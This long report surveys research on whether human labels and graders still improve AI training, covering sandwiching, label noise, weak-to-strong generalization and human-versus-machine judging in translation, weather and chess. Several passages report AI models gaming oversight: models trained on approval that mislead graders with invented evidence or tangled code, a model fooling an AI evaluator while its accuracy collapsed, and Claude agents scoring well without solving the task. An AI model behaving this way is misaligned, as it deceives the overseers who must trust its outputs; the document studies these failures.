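Non-experts are in a stronger position when the task is to build what they want. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) studied people who want a website but don't know how to specify one. The system breaks the project into a tree of small decisions and asks the user to pick from or rank a few options for each. The user can also reply "don't care" or "don't know". The system uses the answers to revise the remaining questions, then writes a requirements document for the programmers. The score is the share of the intended requirements that the document meets.

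| Model writing the document | No interaction | Ordinary chat | Tree of decisions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 48% | 50% | 67% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% | 57% | 62% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46% | 36% | 55% |

Zhou and colleagues highlight a 54% relative gain over ordinary chat with Gemini. But ordinary chat with Gemini did worse than letting a coding tool write the document from the user's first request, which is the equivalent of deference here. Compared with that baseline, the relative gain is 19% for Gemini, about 4% for Claude and 39% for GPT-5.

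Most of the evidence comes from simulations in which one AI played the users and another did the scoring. One real non-expert also tried the interaction on ten projects, and the documents improved as that person answered more questions. Showing that the method helps real users would require many more people and a comparison with ordinary chat.

The researchers also trained the model that asks the questions. One version learned only from the simulated users' feedback, with a penalty for each "don't care" answer. Another also learned from an AI evaluator that could see the intended requirements. In two test set-ups, the first version improved about 30% as much as the second. This comparison is close to what Cotra proposed to measure, although no people took part in the training and an AI stood in for the expert.

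Only the users know what kind of website they want, so their choices may remain useful even if the model becomes much better at designing websites.

### When no expert is above the model

Sandwiching becomes less informative as the model's accuracy approaches the experts'. If the model is 88% accurate and experts are 90% accurate, a method that closes half the gap raises accuracy by one percentage point. Measuring that gain with a standard error of half a percentage point takes about 8,000 questions per condition if the two conditions use separate questions, whereas Bowman's participants answered 100.

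Once the model is better than the experts, they can no longer reliably judge its answers. They will mark some correct answers as wrong, so a method that leads non-experts to accept those answers will look like a failure. Models have already passed the expert level on MMLU, one of Bowman's two tasks. Leading models now score above 90%, the figure used to represent expert performance in 2022.

The referee could also be a program. Non-experts with AI help could judge whether a mathematical argument in ordinary language is correct, while the researchers use a proof checker to establish the truth. This experiment could still work with models that are better than every mathematician. But developers need human graders least where a program can check the answer, and success on proofs wouldn't guarantee success on legal briefs or treatment plans.

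Researchers can also recreate the gap by making the non-experts weaker, for example by hiding a text or limiting their time. Experts without the handicap can still check the result. But the method may succeed by making up for the handicap, as a quotation does when the story is hidden, and fail when graders have all the information but can't understand it. A developer should therefore test the method on tasks that non-experts get wrong even with the full text and plenty of time, and compare the result with the score graders would get by accepting the model's answer.

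## How can a lab tell whether human labels still improve training?

Most sandwiching experiments don't involve training. People question a model, and researchers score the answers. Developers also buy human judgments to train models, and they need to know whether those judgments make the trained model better. Label accuracy is a poor guide to this, because a model can become more accurate than its labels if their errors are random, but it tends to learn errors that follow a pattern.

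### Random errors and systematic errors

Suppose graders mark medical answers as right or wrong, and 75% of their labels are correct. If every label has the same independent chance of being wrong, the errors largely cancel out. When 25 answers in the training data make the same claim about a drug, there is a more than 99% chance that most of their labels are right, so the model can learn whether the claim is true. But suppose instead that the graders mislabel only the quarter of answers that depend on a recently changed guideline. The labels are still 75% accurate, but the model learns the old guideline.

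Random errors make labels less useful. If a share e of the labels is wrong at random and the pattern in them is faint, n labels are roughly as useful as n(1 − 2e)² perfect ones. At 75% accuracy, it takes about four labels to match one perfect label.

Reward models can tolerate a lot of label noise. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model trained with 25% random label noise stayed competitive with one trained on the original labels. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes a test in which noise reversed 33.6% of 300,000 comparisons. Performance followed the same trend as with clean labels, but averaging out the noise probably takes more comparisons. A small pilot could therefore make noisy human labels look useless even though a larger set would help.

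Some systematic errors are harmless too. *Beyond Binary Preferences* found that shifting the whole rating scale made little difference. A grader who is equally harsh on everything still ranks responses correctly. The harmful errors favor one kind of response over another. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers graders whose condition while working raises the probability that they prefer a response from 0.50 to 0.53. A reward model that fits these labels gives such responses a reward advantage of ln(0.53/0.47) = 0.12. This advantage is small, but it recurs across a whole class of prompts, and the developer then trains the language model to produce whatever earns a higher reward.

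Human labels seem to contain errors of this kind. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found that graders' inconsistencies in two datasets leaned in particular directions. Removing the most inconsistent graders reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, measured the damage wrong labels do by reversing some of the labels in a public preference dataset. Reversing a random 16% of them halved the average gap between the rewards for preferred and rejected responses in a small reward model. Halving the gap in a larger model took 33%. The effect also depended heavily on which labels were wrong. Reversing the 30% of labels where the two responses were closest in quality changed the small model's preference on 40% of pairs, almost as many as reversing half of all labels at random. Reversing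 the 30% where the responses differed most clearly changed its preference on only 23% of pairs. People are presumably least reliable on the close pairs.

Agreement with held-out labels, the usual check on a reward model, barely showed the damage, falling by only 0.9 percentage points when 10% of labels were reversed. Wu also had each reward model pick the best of up to 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, and scored the picks with a reward model trained on the original labels. With half the labels reversed, the picks were no better than random, even though the reward model's own scores kept rising as it had more responses to choose from. The scoring model learned from ordinary human labels, so its scores aren't ground truth. But testing what a reward model selects is more informative than testing agreement alone.

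### Learning from a weaker supervisor

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied what happens when the labels come from someone less capable than the model. At OpenAI, they trained a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a much stronger model on those. The small model stood in for human graders. They also trained the strong model on correct labels, to find out how well it could do. Their measure, the performance gap recovered (PGR), works like the share of the gap closed in a sandwiching experiment, with the supervisor's score as the baseline:

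PGR = (student's score − supervisor's score) / (score with correct labels − supervisor's score)

With a GPT-2-level supervisor, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap on 22 language tasks. This rose to nearly 80% when the training also rewarded GPT-4 for being confident in its own answers, even where they contradicted the labels. But on the preference data that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models, student models recovered only about 10%. Of the three tasks tested, this one is the closest to what developers buy human judgments for.

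Burns and colleagues also made sets of labels that were equally accurate but had different kinds of errors. Student models learned to ignore random errors and became much more accurate than their labels, but they tended to copy predictable errors. In an extreme test, the researchers put the supervisor's label in every prompt so that the student could easily copy it. The average PGR fell from about 20% to almost zero. The researchers warn that human errors may be easier to copy than a small model's, because large models have learned so much about how people write and think.

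A student can also train for too long on its supervisor's labels. When the gap in ability was large, students often improved at first, then began to learn the supervisor's errors and got worse before finishing one pass through the training data. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), a theoretical paper, likewise recommends against training for too long on weak labels. So if a model gets worse as a developer adds human labels, fewer labels may still help.

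A high PGR doesn't show that the labels were needed, because it compares the student with its supervisor. The strong model might have done as well without any weak labels. In the same study, the largest models did about as well on many tasks when prompted with five correctly labelled examples as they did after full training. To measure how much signal human labels add, a developer has to compare the student with the same model trained on the best available AI labels.

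PGR can also be unstable. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) found this in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, where they trained reward models on weaker models' preferences and got one PGR of 1,537.5%. A student would get that score if it gained 1.23 points when correct labels would have gained it only 0.08. Gains also often failed to carry over to other preference datasets. Even with a method designed to prevent this, one student beat its supervisor by 0.33 points on the dataset it was trained for but fell 2.61 points behind on another.

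Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* reports that two human researchers spent a week improving weak-to-strong training for a small Qwen model and reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 23%. A team of Claude agents then reached 97% in five more days, for about $18,000. But the gain vanished in production, according to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*. Anthropic also reports that the agents found unexpected ways to score well without solving the problem, and concludes that designing good tests is now the main bottleneck in this kind of research.

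### Many cheap labels or a few good ones

A developer with a fixed budget can buy many cheap labels or a few expensive ones. Mallen and Belrose (2024) looked for the best split in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*. They trained Llama 3 8B on yes-or-no language tasks, first with labels from a much smaller model and then with correct labels. The table shows the best result for each budget, averaged over three tasks. The unit of the budget is the cost of one correct label, which is assumed to equal the cost of ten cheap ones.

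| Budget | Accuracy | Share of labels that are cheap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 17 | 60% | 100% |
| 65 | 70% | 100% |
| 257 | 77% | 90% |
| 1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| 4,097 | 87% | 0% |

Mallen and Belrose describe three regimes. With a very small budget, the developer can't buy enough correct labels for the model to learn much, so cheap ones are better. With a large budget, it is best to buy only correct labels. With a budget in between, the developer can buy enough cheap labels for the model to learn nearly everything it can from them, and should spend the rest on correct ones.

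The budgets at which one regime replaces another depend on the model. Mallen and Belrose found some evidence that larger models need fewer labels. On MMLU questions, 256 correct labels were enough to elicit most of Llama 3 70B's knowledge, but were not reliably enough for the 8B version. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% with about ten labels. If this pattern holds for newer models, noisy human labels will stop being useful before expert labels do, because a capable model needs only a few good examples to learn the intended task.

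These experiments used a small model's errors in place of human ones, on tasks that Llama already partly knew how to do. A developer would have to find the thresholds again for each new task and model. Many developers today get their cheap labels from an AI grader rather than from people, and their expensive ones from experts.

### The direct test

To find out whether human labels improve training, a developer can train otherwise identical models on different labels, as the Chinese developers in Huxiu's report do when they test the data they buy. The test has five steps:

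1. Start from one model and one set of prompts, and fix the training procedure and the labelling budget.
2. Spend the whole budget on human labels for the first version, on AI labels for the second, and on a mixture for the third.
3. Train each version several times, since results vary from run to run.
4. Compare the versions on outcomes that neither kind of grader decided, such as hidden software tests, proof checks or laboratory results.
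5. Repeat the comparison on prompts from a different source.

The added signal is the mixture's score minus the score with AI labels alone.

The equal budget matters because human labels cost far more than AI labels. At Lambert's prices, $10,000 buys at most 10,000 human labels but more than a million AI labels. If AI labels stop improving the model after the first 100,000, the developer can spend half the budget on human labels and lose almost nothing by buying fewer AI labels, so even a modest improvement from the human labels makes them worth buying.

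Published experiments cover parts of this test. Older comparisons of human and AI feedback found little difference. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) describes a 2024 comparison in which people showed no significant preference between models trained on human feedback and models trained on AI feedback for summaries and helpful dialogue. Because people judged the outputs, the comparison wouldn't reveal errors that human graders can't see.

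*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), from researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, had a model produce its own labels by searching for a set that fit together well according to the model. On three tasks, training on these labels worked as well as training on gold labels and better than training on crowd workers' labels. The researchers also trained a chat assistant without human labels and compared it with one trained on human labels of the quality Anthropic uses for its products. The two were equal on average, but the assistant trained without human labels did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and coding. The value of human labels can therefore differ by subject within one model, which a single average would not show.

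The best evidence for human labels comes from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which describes reward models built at the Chinese company Skywork AI. The team started with a reward model trained on a small, carefully checked set of preferences, then added more pairs after checking them in different ways. The average benchmark score rose by 2.3 points when people did the checking, but by only 0.1 points when AI graders did. Showing the AI graders similar examples that people had already labelled raised the score 0.9 points above plain AI checking.

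A second experiment shows that the benefit depended on how people worked:

| How people checked the pairs | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| No added pairs | 71.0 |
| Conversation and two responses only | 71.4 |
| The same, plus AI-written notes on what to look for | 72.1 |
| The same, plus strict rules, search engines and AI assistants | 74.2 |

Before the experiment, reward models trained on the three groups of pairs already differed by up to 0.6 points, so the 0.4-point gain from people working without help could easily be luck. The 3.2-point gain from people with tools is much too large to be luck. But Liu and colleagues don't report how well the AI graders would have done with the same search engines and rules, so some of the benefit may come from the tools rather than the people. They also suggest that their AI graders may not have been good enough. Today's models are considerably stronger,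 so a developer would need to run the comparison again before relying on it.

### Mixing human and AI labels

In *Hybrid Preferences*, Miranda, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected both human and AI labels for 10,000 preference pairs and trained a model to predict how well a reward model would perform for any split of the pairs between human and AI labels. Reward models trained on the split predicted to be best scored 7% to 13% higher on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, than those trained on either kind of label alone. Human labels helped most on prompts that were moderately complex or raised moderate safety concerns.

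That improvement may overstate the practical benefit. Liu and colleagues compared 31 reward models and found that raising a RewardBench score from about 80 to above 90 didn't reliably improve scores on newer tests. When Miranda and colleagues used their reward models to choose the best of several responses, the mixture was only 2% to 3% better. That gain still suggests the human labels add signal, but a developer has to weigh it against their price.

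Routing can also send the hard cases to an AI grader and leave the routine ones to human judgment, the reverse of what most work on routing assumes. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* proposes using a reward model trained on human preferences for most cases and a strong AI grader when the reward model is unsure. The reward model is fast and cheap to run, while the AI grader handles unfamiliar inputs better.

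### Finding where the curve flattens

A developer who finds that human labels help still has to decide how many to buy. The usual method is a learning curve. The developer keeps the AI labels fixed, adds human labels in doubling amounts, and plots the improvement.

Suppose 1,000 human labels improve accuracy on an independent test by 2 points, 2,000 by 3 points, 4,000 by 3.5 and 8,000 by 3.75. The last 4,000 labels added a quarter of a point. At $1 to $10 per label, that is $16,000 to $160,000 per point, and further gains would cost at least as much. If scores vary by half a point between training runs, the developer would need many runs to confirm that the last doubling helped at all.

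People may still have more to offer when the curve is flat. The model may have learned everything the existing labels can teach, the test may be saturated, or the labels may share errors that more labels of the same kind can't fix. To distinguish these causes, the developer can add a small batch of much better labels, for example from experts with more time and tools. If the score rises, the quality of the earlier labels was the limit. In the Skywork experiment, for example, people without help added almost nothing, while people with tools added 3.2 points.

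Liu and colleagues also plotted scores against the total amount of data. Scores kept rising as they added checked preference pairs, but adding 12 million unchecked pairs didn't improve on the starting model. They also improved the model by reversing the labels on pairs that had failed the checks and training on those pairs. Labels that are wrong more than half the time are still informative if the developer knows that they are. However, AI graders labelled most of this data, so the curves don't show where human labels stopped being worth their price. Liu and colleagues also cite a study in which more data improved the learning of objective preferences but not subjective ones, so developers should draw separate curves for the two.

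### When approval rises and correctness doesn't

Human labels can also make a model worse in ways human graders don't notice. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models to earn human approval, then checked whether the models' answers were more often correct (*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*).

The researchers used two tasks. In the first, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story from QuALITY and argued for its choice. Graders had the story and three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second, a model wrote programs for coding problems from APPS, and computer science and engineering students had ten minutes to test each program. The researchers trained two QuALITY models, one with a reward model based on judgments of similar arguments and one with a reward model based on general chatbot preferences. For APPS, the reward was passing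 the two simplest tests, which roughly imitated how the students checked programs.

Correctness hardly changed in any of the three cases, but the graders did much worse after training:

| Training reward | Change in approval | Graders' error rate | Wrong answers that graders accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| QuALITY, similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| QuALITY, chatbot preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
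| APPS, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

On QuALITY, the trained models invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. On APPS, they wrote tangled programs that passed the students' tests but failed others. As a control, Wen and colleagues rewarded other models for true correctness. Those models became more accurate, and their mistakes misled graders far less often.

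The QuALITY results are now in serious doubt because Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found major bugs in the code, as they report in *Is the evidence in "Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF" valid?* The training set-up had cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. A model trained this way can learn to be persuasive but not to be right. When they fixed the bugs and reran the version with chatbot preferences on a newer model, training appeared to greatly improve correctness. According to a comment on the critique, Wen defends the original set-up as realistic.

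The critics reran only one of the three cases, and they don't dispute that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead. Their result suggests that this incentive matters most when the model can't find the right answer. When it can, being right may be the easiest way to win approval, if graders can recognise a right answer.

In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), training on human feedback raised the share of responses with a perfect satisfaction rating to over 80%, but it also increased empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and statements that are true but misleading. Switching to AI graders doesn't remove the problem. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes a model trained on an AI evaluator's answers to questions about its solutions. The model's accuracy rose at first, then collapsed while the reward kept climbing, because it had found ways to get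 favorable answers for wrong solutions.

### Tracking the gap

The way to detect this is to compare approval with independently checked correctness throughout training. The developer sets aside prompts whose answers can be checked, never trains on them, and has graders judge the model's answers at regular intervals without seeing the check. The gap is

approval rate − correctness rate = share of answers wrongly accepted − share wrongly rejected

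Suppose 60% of a model's answers are correct both before and after training, but the share that graders approve rises from 62% to 78%. The gap between approval and accuracy has grown from 2 to 18 points, and the graders' higher opinion of the model is unfounded. If both rates rise and the gap stays the same, the result is much less worrying.

The developer should also record wrongful acceptances and wrongful rejections separately, because they can cancel out. If graders wrongly accept 10% of answers and wrongly reject another 10%, the approval rate equals the share of correct answers even though a fifth of the verdicts are wrong. As a model becomes more capable than its graders, wrongful rejections may become more common, and the approval rate may fall below the share of correct answers. Training on those rejections would push the model away from correct answers that its graders don't understand.

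A small number of checked answers can also keep training from collapsing. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, giving the evaluator correct answers for 10% of the prompts prevented the collapse, and even 1% was enough. This suggests that a developer could replace most human judgments with AI ones and spend the savings on a small set of answers that are very likely to be correct. The experiment used reasoning problems with definite answers, though, and it's unclear how well the approach would work for advice or writing.

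### What people now contribute to training

Some developers now use people mainly to guide AI graders and check their work. At Skywork, people labelled a relatively small set of pairs. They used search engines and AI assistants but had to make the final decision themselves. They also edited AI-written, rubric-like guidelines for judging individual pairs. The team used the human labels to find the reward model's mistakes, then had AI graders label more pairs like the ones it got wrong, with similar human-labelled pairs as examples. People took no part in a second stage, which covered tens of millions of pairs.

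For mathematics and code, developers can often replace preference labels with a program that checks the answer or runs tests. People still have to write the problems and make sure that the tests accept correct solutions. Many of the tests in SWE-bench Verified reject them.

People can also supply principles in place of individual judgments. In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution that it uses to train its Claude models. The document mostly explains why Claude should act in certain ways, and it sets firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases. A learning curve can't measure the value of such a document, because there is no number of labels to increase. A developer could instead train models with and without a particular principle and compare their behaviour on the cases it was meant to affect. Writing principles takes very little human work per training example, because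 an AI grader can apply one sentence to millions of responses, but a badly written sentence will be applied just as consistently.

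## What happened in fields where machines caught up with human judges earlier?

Most experiments with AI graders are only a few years old. Machine translation, weather forecasting and chess have longer records of how people performed as machines caught up. In each field, some measure suggested that people had stopped adding anything, and later evidence helps show whether that measure was right.

### Translation: the parity claim of 2018

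In March 2018, Microsoft researchers reported that their system translated Chinese news into English as well as people did. *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* defined parity as no statistically significant difference between graders' scores for machine translations and for human ones. Worse graders make this kind of parity easier to reach, because noisy scores can hide a real difference, and graders who miss errors will score flawed translations as highly as good ones. A stricter definition would require enough good judgments to rule out any difference large enough to matter.

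Critics soon found that the result depended on who graded and what they saw. *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* (Läubli, Sennrich and Volk, 2018) showed that graders preferred human translations more strongly when they read whole documents instead of single sentences. If a name is translated in two different ways, for example, each sentence can look fine on its own. *Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018) found that professional translators agreed with each other more than non-experts did and saw a wider gap between human and machine translations. Some of the Chinese source text had also been translated from English, which raised the machines' scores. On text originally written in Chinese, even Microsoft's own graders rated the human translations significantly higher.

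Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, made a larger comparison using translations from WMT, a yearly competition for translation systems. Crowd workers and professional translators rated the same human and machine translations on a scale from 0 to 6. The table compares the best human translation with the best machine translation.

| Graders | English to German | Chinese to English |
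| --- | --- | --- |
| Crowd workers | Human ahead by 0.20 | Machine ahead by 0.02 |
| Professionals | Human ahead by 1.21 | Human ahead by 0.31 |

A separate group of professionals marked every error, with a penalty of 5 points for most major errors and 1 for most minor ones. They also ranked all the human translations above all the machine ones. Major errors account for more than half of the gap in German and nearly all of it in English. Most of those errors were mistranslations, which are less a matter of taste, so the gap probably isn't just due to professionals liking the way other professionals write.

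Linguists produced one of the German translations by rewording an existing human translation as much as possible. It came last of ten in WMT's official human evaluation, but the professionals placed it third, ahead of every machine. Freitag and colleagues suggest that less expert graders prefer literal translations because they are easier to check.

The shrinking gap in crowd ratings therefore showed that the crowd workers had little useful signal left to add, not that machines had reached parity. Nearly all the automatic metrics that Freitag and colleagues tested matched the professionals' ranking of machine systems better than WMT's official human scores did. But the metrics couldn't replace the professionals. When the ranking also included human translations, the metrics' average rank correlation with the professionals fell from 0.64 to 0.12 for German and from 0.44 to 0.16 for English.

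### Translation in 2026

Professionals now have trouble agreeing too. In *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, an Apple study, Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026) compared professional annotators with four AI graders. Chance-corrected agreement, both among the people and between people and models, was mostly below 0.667, a common minimum for drawing even tentative conclusions.

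On data from WMT's 2025 evaluation, the best of the four, Gemini 2.5 Flash, agreed with people significantly better than people agreed with each other in 8 of 44 combinations of language pair and text type, and significantly worse in 20. The study didn't use the strongest models of 2026 and turned off reasoning for most of its open-weight models, so its results probably understate how well AI graders can do.

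Translation graders agreed less about minor errors than major ones. Almaghout and colleagues measured how far two annotators' error marks overlapped, on a scale from 0 to 1. For major errors, the overlap was 0.45 between two people and 0.43 between a person and Gemini. For minor errors, it was 0.33 between two people and 0.17 between a person and Gemini. As translation systems improve, minor errors make up more of the difference between them, so graders increasingly have to rely on these less consistent judgments.

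Professionals can still provide useful signal when they often disagree on individual segments. In 2020, the two groups of professionals agreed only moderately on individual segments, but their rankings of whole systems were nearly the same, because averaging over many segments removes much of the noise. Developers do need more labels when agreement is low. Freitag and colleagues estimated that a reliable ranking took about 950 expert ratings per system for English to German and 3,700 for Chinese to English.

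People also still catch some errors that models miss. About 60% of the translations into Egyptian Arabic in the 2025 data were in Modern Standard Arabic. The human annotators consistently scored these zero, as instructed. All four models had the same instructions but scored them highly because the translations were otherwise accurate. A single native speaker would have been very valuable here, even if the models had been better on every other language.

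Elsewhere the human labels may be the problem. For translations from English into Hindi and Thai, two rounds of human annotation agreed with each other about as often as expected by chance, or less, while Gemini agreed much better with one round than with the other. Almaghout and colleagues take this as a sign that one round was faulty, and suggest using models to find such rounds. The suggestion is reasonable, but agreement with a model doesn't show which round was right, because a round whose annotators consulted an AI tool would also agree better with Gemini.

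An entry in WMT's 2026 competition for automatic graders shows why the field still needs human judgments. The AI grader in *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) ranked human-edited machine translations best, with an average rank of 1.3, while translations that people wrote from scratch averaged 13.3. The edited translations may really be better, or the grader may give better ranks to translations that stay close to the source, as the less expert graders did in 2020. The paper leaves the question to WMT's human evaluation.

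WMT still uses human judges but has changed what it asks them to do. For 2026, it planned to have people compare translations side by side and evaluate every system except obvious outliers (WMT, 2026). According to *In the Blind* (2026), the results contain more than 100,000 annotated items and 561,481 marked errors.

In *Last Translation Benchmark* (Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues, 2026), contributors find a text that most leading systems mistranslate, then write rules for what a correct translation must do. One text says that two new nurses share the men's 100-metre world record. The nurses must be men, but the usual Czech word for "nurse" is feminine, so the rule forbids that word. An AI grader that would have made this mistake can still apply the rule. The rule is a human judgment that can be used to grade every later system, but it covers only a problem that somebody has already noticed.

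### Weather: people against the guidance they start from

Forecasters at the US National Weather Service see computer guidance before they issue a forecast. Comparing their forecasts with that guidance shows directly what the forecasters add. Many of the medical trials couldn't show this because they didn't test the model alone.

Baars, Mass and Albright, in *Performance of National Weather Service Forecasts Versus Model Output Statistics*, made this comparison for 30 US cities from July to November 2003. The guidance came from four weather models, statistically corrected for each location, and they also averaged the four. Lower numbers are better throughout the table, and the rain score is the average squared error of the forecast probabilities.

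| Forecast | Temperature error | Error when temperature changed by 10°F or more in a day | Rain score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Official human forecast | 2.35°F | 3.64°F | 0.094 |
| Best single model | 2.56°F | 3.63°F | 0.093 |
| Average of four models | 2.29°F | 3.48°F | 0.090 |

For temperature, people beat each individual model but not a simple average of the models. They did slightly better than the average on daytime highs and worse on night-time lows. On days with large temperature changes, when one might expect experience to matter most, the average beat people by more than usual. The study covered only a few months, mostly in the warm season, and the differences were small.

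A longer study found much the same thing nine years later. Novak, Bailey and colleagues, in *Precipitation and Temperature Forecast Performance at the Weather Prediction Center*, scored forecasts of at least an inch of rain in a day by

hits / (hits + misses + false alarms)

On this score, people were 20% to 40% better than two American models and 5% to 15% better than the leading European one. But in 2012, they did no better than an automatic combination of models that was available about an hour earlier. The same was true for extreme rain, defined as three inches in a day. People forecast it much better than single models one day ahead, but not significantly better three days ahead.

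Novak and colleagues also show that much of what people had added to temperature forecasts was the correction of recurring errors, which a simple program could learn to do. People's forecasts of daily highs were significantly better than those of all the raw models. But after a program subtracted each model's recent average error, the average of the European model's many runs was significantly better than people's forecasts for five to seven days ahead.

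Forecasters seemed to do better when they made large changes. When they moved a temperature by 8°F or more from one standard form of guidance, they reduced the error by around 15%, compared with about 5% for small changes. This doesn't contradict the 2003 result, because unusual weather doesn't necessarily give a forecaster a good reason to disagree with the guidance. The forecasters could also see other models, so some of the 15% may come from those. Measuring the forecasters' own contribution would require comparing them with the best automatic combination of models on the same days.

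### Hurricanes and Google DeepMind's model

Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*, scored the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts for 2025 against the available models, which now include the average of many runs of Google DeepMind's AI model. Track errors are in nautical miles and wind speed errors are in knots.

| Forecast | Atlantic, official | Atlantic, DeepMind | Eastern Pacific, official | Eastern Pacific, DeepMind |
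| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Track, 1 day ahead | 31.1 | 26.4 | 27.3 | 27.5 |
| Track, 3 days | 81.4 | 66.5 | 52.6 | 45.3 |
| Track, 5 days | 168.5 | 173.1 | 111.9 | 87.3 |
| Wind speed, 1 day | 9.3 | 9.4 | 7.9 | 8.6 |
| Wind speed, 3 days | 14.6 | 14.6 | 10.5 | 12.9 |
| Wind speed, 5 days | 20.4 | 21.9 | 14.2 | 16.7 |

DeepMind's model usually predicted a storm's path better than the official forecasts did, but in every row of the table the official forecasts predicted its strength at least as well as the model. The five-day figures are uncertain because they come from 59 Atlantic and 49 Pacific forecasts, many of them for the same storms.

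These figures are also a little unfair to the forecasters, who couldn't know before the season which model would be best. The official track forecasts beat almost all the other guidance, and 2025 was the forecasters' first season using AI models. But this excuse was weaker by 2026. Through early September that year, DeepMind's track forecasts were up to 30% more accurate than the official ones five days ahead, according to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). But its wind-speed forecasts were about as good as the official ones, and an automatic combination of models beat both.

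Human forecasters may still have an advantage when a storm strengthens by at least 30 knots in a day. Cangialosi and colleagues report that, from 2023 to 2025, forecasters detected more of these cases than the models and scored higher on the formula Novak and colleagues used for rain. But DeepMind's model wasn't available for most of that period, so it isn't clear that forecasters are better than the current best model at predicting these cases.

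Some of the official forecasts' extra track error arises because the Hurricane Center deliberately changes its forecasts gradually, so that officials can plan evacuations. Models can shift a storm's predicted path back and forth every few hours. When Hurricane Lowell passed Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's forecasts had a smaller average error than the official ones but shifted far more between updates. A developer could test whether a human is needed to balance accuracy and stability by smoothing DeepMind's forecasts automatically and comparing them with the official ones on both measures.

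In weather forecasting, comparing people with an average of models gave the earliest warning that human forecasters were losing their advantage. It showed this for temperature forecasts in 2003, when people still beat every individual model. The warning was correct for the variables it covered, but it would have been a poor guide to forecasts of hurricane wind speed more than twenty years later.

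### Chess: when the wins stopped

Chess is a popular example of people and machines doing better together than machines alone. It is hard to find direct tests of a person using a chess program, or engine, against the same engine playing alone. In the forum thread *Correspondence ICCF Champion Vs Top Engine?*, the engine developer Larry Kaufman estimated that a top correspondence player with an engine might score 65% against the engine alone, but added that this might hold only if the engine had a poor opening book (a stored set of opening moves) or none. If so, much of the person's contribution is preparation that could be written down once and given to the engine.

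The best game records come from correspondence chess, in which both players may use engines and think about a move for days. If human skill still adds something, the stronger players should win some of these games.

Wins have nearly disappeared at the top level of correspondence chess. The winner of the 28th world championship won four games in the final, according to ChessBase's *A 30 month tournament*. In the 32nd final, which ended in 2022, nobody except the last-placed player won or lost more than two games, according to a poster in *USA's Jon Edwards is 32nd World Correspondence Chess Champion*. In the next final, the first 126 games to finish were all draws. If those games are typical, fewer than about 2.4% of games at this level have a winner.

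One strong player's record suggests when machines caught up with humans in correspondence chess. In the forum thread *correspondence chess in the age of NNUE*, a player rated 2530 reports winning about a quarter of more than 500 games, but only two since 2017, one of them because of a clerical error. The player attributes the decline to engines having become better than the player at chess.

In correspondence chess, the rising share of draws was an early sign that human players were contributing less. Nickel (2015), in *Correspondence Chess*, asked the game's international federation to discuss the rise and proposed partial credit for a stalemate. By about 2022, the human contribution was very hard to detect in the results of the top events.

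However, draws don't show that the human partner contributes nothing. Good play by both sides usually leads to a draw, so chess results saturate, as benchmark scores do. A person might still find slightly better moves without ever turning them into a win. The Spectator Australia notes that a leading engine championship avoids this problem by starting games from risky, unbalanced positions. To test people the same way, researchers could have an engine play each such position twice, once from each side, against an identical engine with a human partner. Both sides would need the same computing power and time.

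### What carries over to grading AI outputs

The weather studies show how much the choice of baseline matters. A developer who compares human graders with one AI grader may find that the humans add signal, even though averaging several AI graders or correcting a known bias would add as much for less money. The fair baseline is the best automatic combination available. Recording the AI grader's verdict before a person changes it, and the size of the change, is also useful because people's large corrections may be worth paying for even if their small ones do little.

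Evaluators should also report results separately for each task, because a single average would hide differences between tasks. In the same season, human hurricane forecasters did worse than machines at predicting storm tracks but as well or better at predicting wind speed. AI graders of translations did reasonably well on major errors but completely failed to notice when a translation used the wrong variety of Arabic.

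Unlike most graders, weather forecasters soon find out whether they were right, which may have helped them stay useful for longer. Their lead over the European model's rain forecasts nearly doubled in five years, and Novak and colleagues think they may have learned when to depart from the model. Someone who compares chatbot answers may never find out which of their judgments were wrong.

Even in weather forecasting, the record used as the truth depends partly on human judgment. After each storm, Hurricane Center staff decide on its official path, which can be 5 to 10 miles from where the storm's centre was at a given moment. That hardly matters for a three-day forecast with an error of 80 nautical miles. But when a grader and a model disagree about a legal brief, a second expert's opinion may be no more reliable than the grader's, so the error in the gold label can be as large as the difference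 the developer wants to measure.

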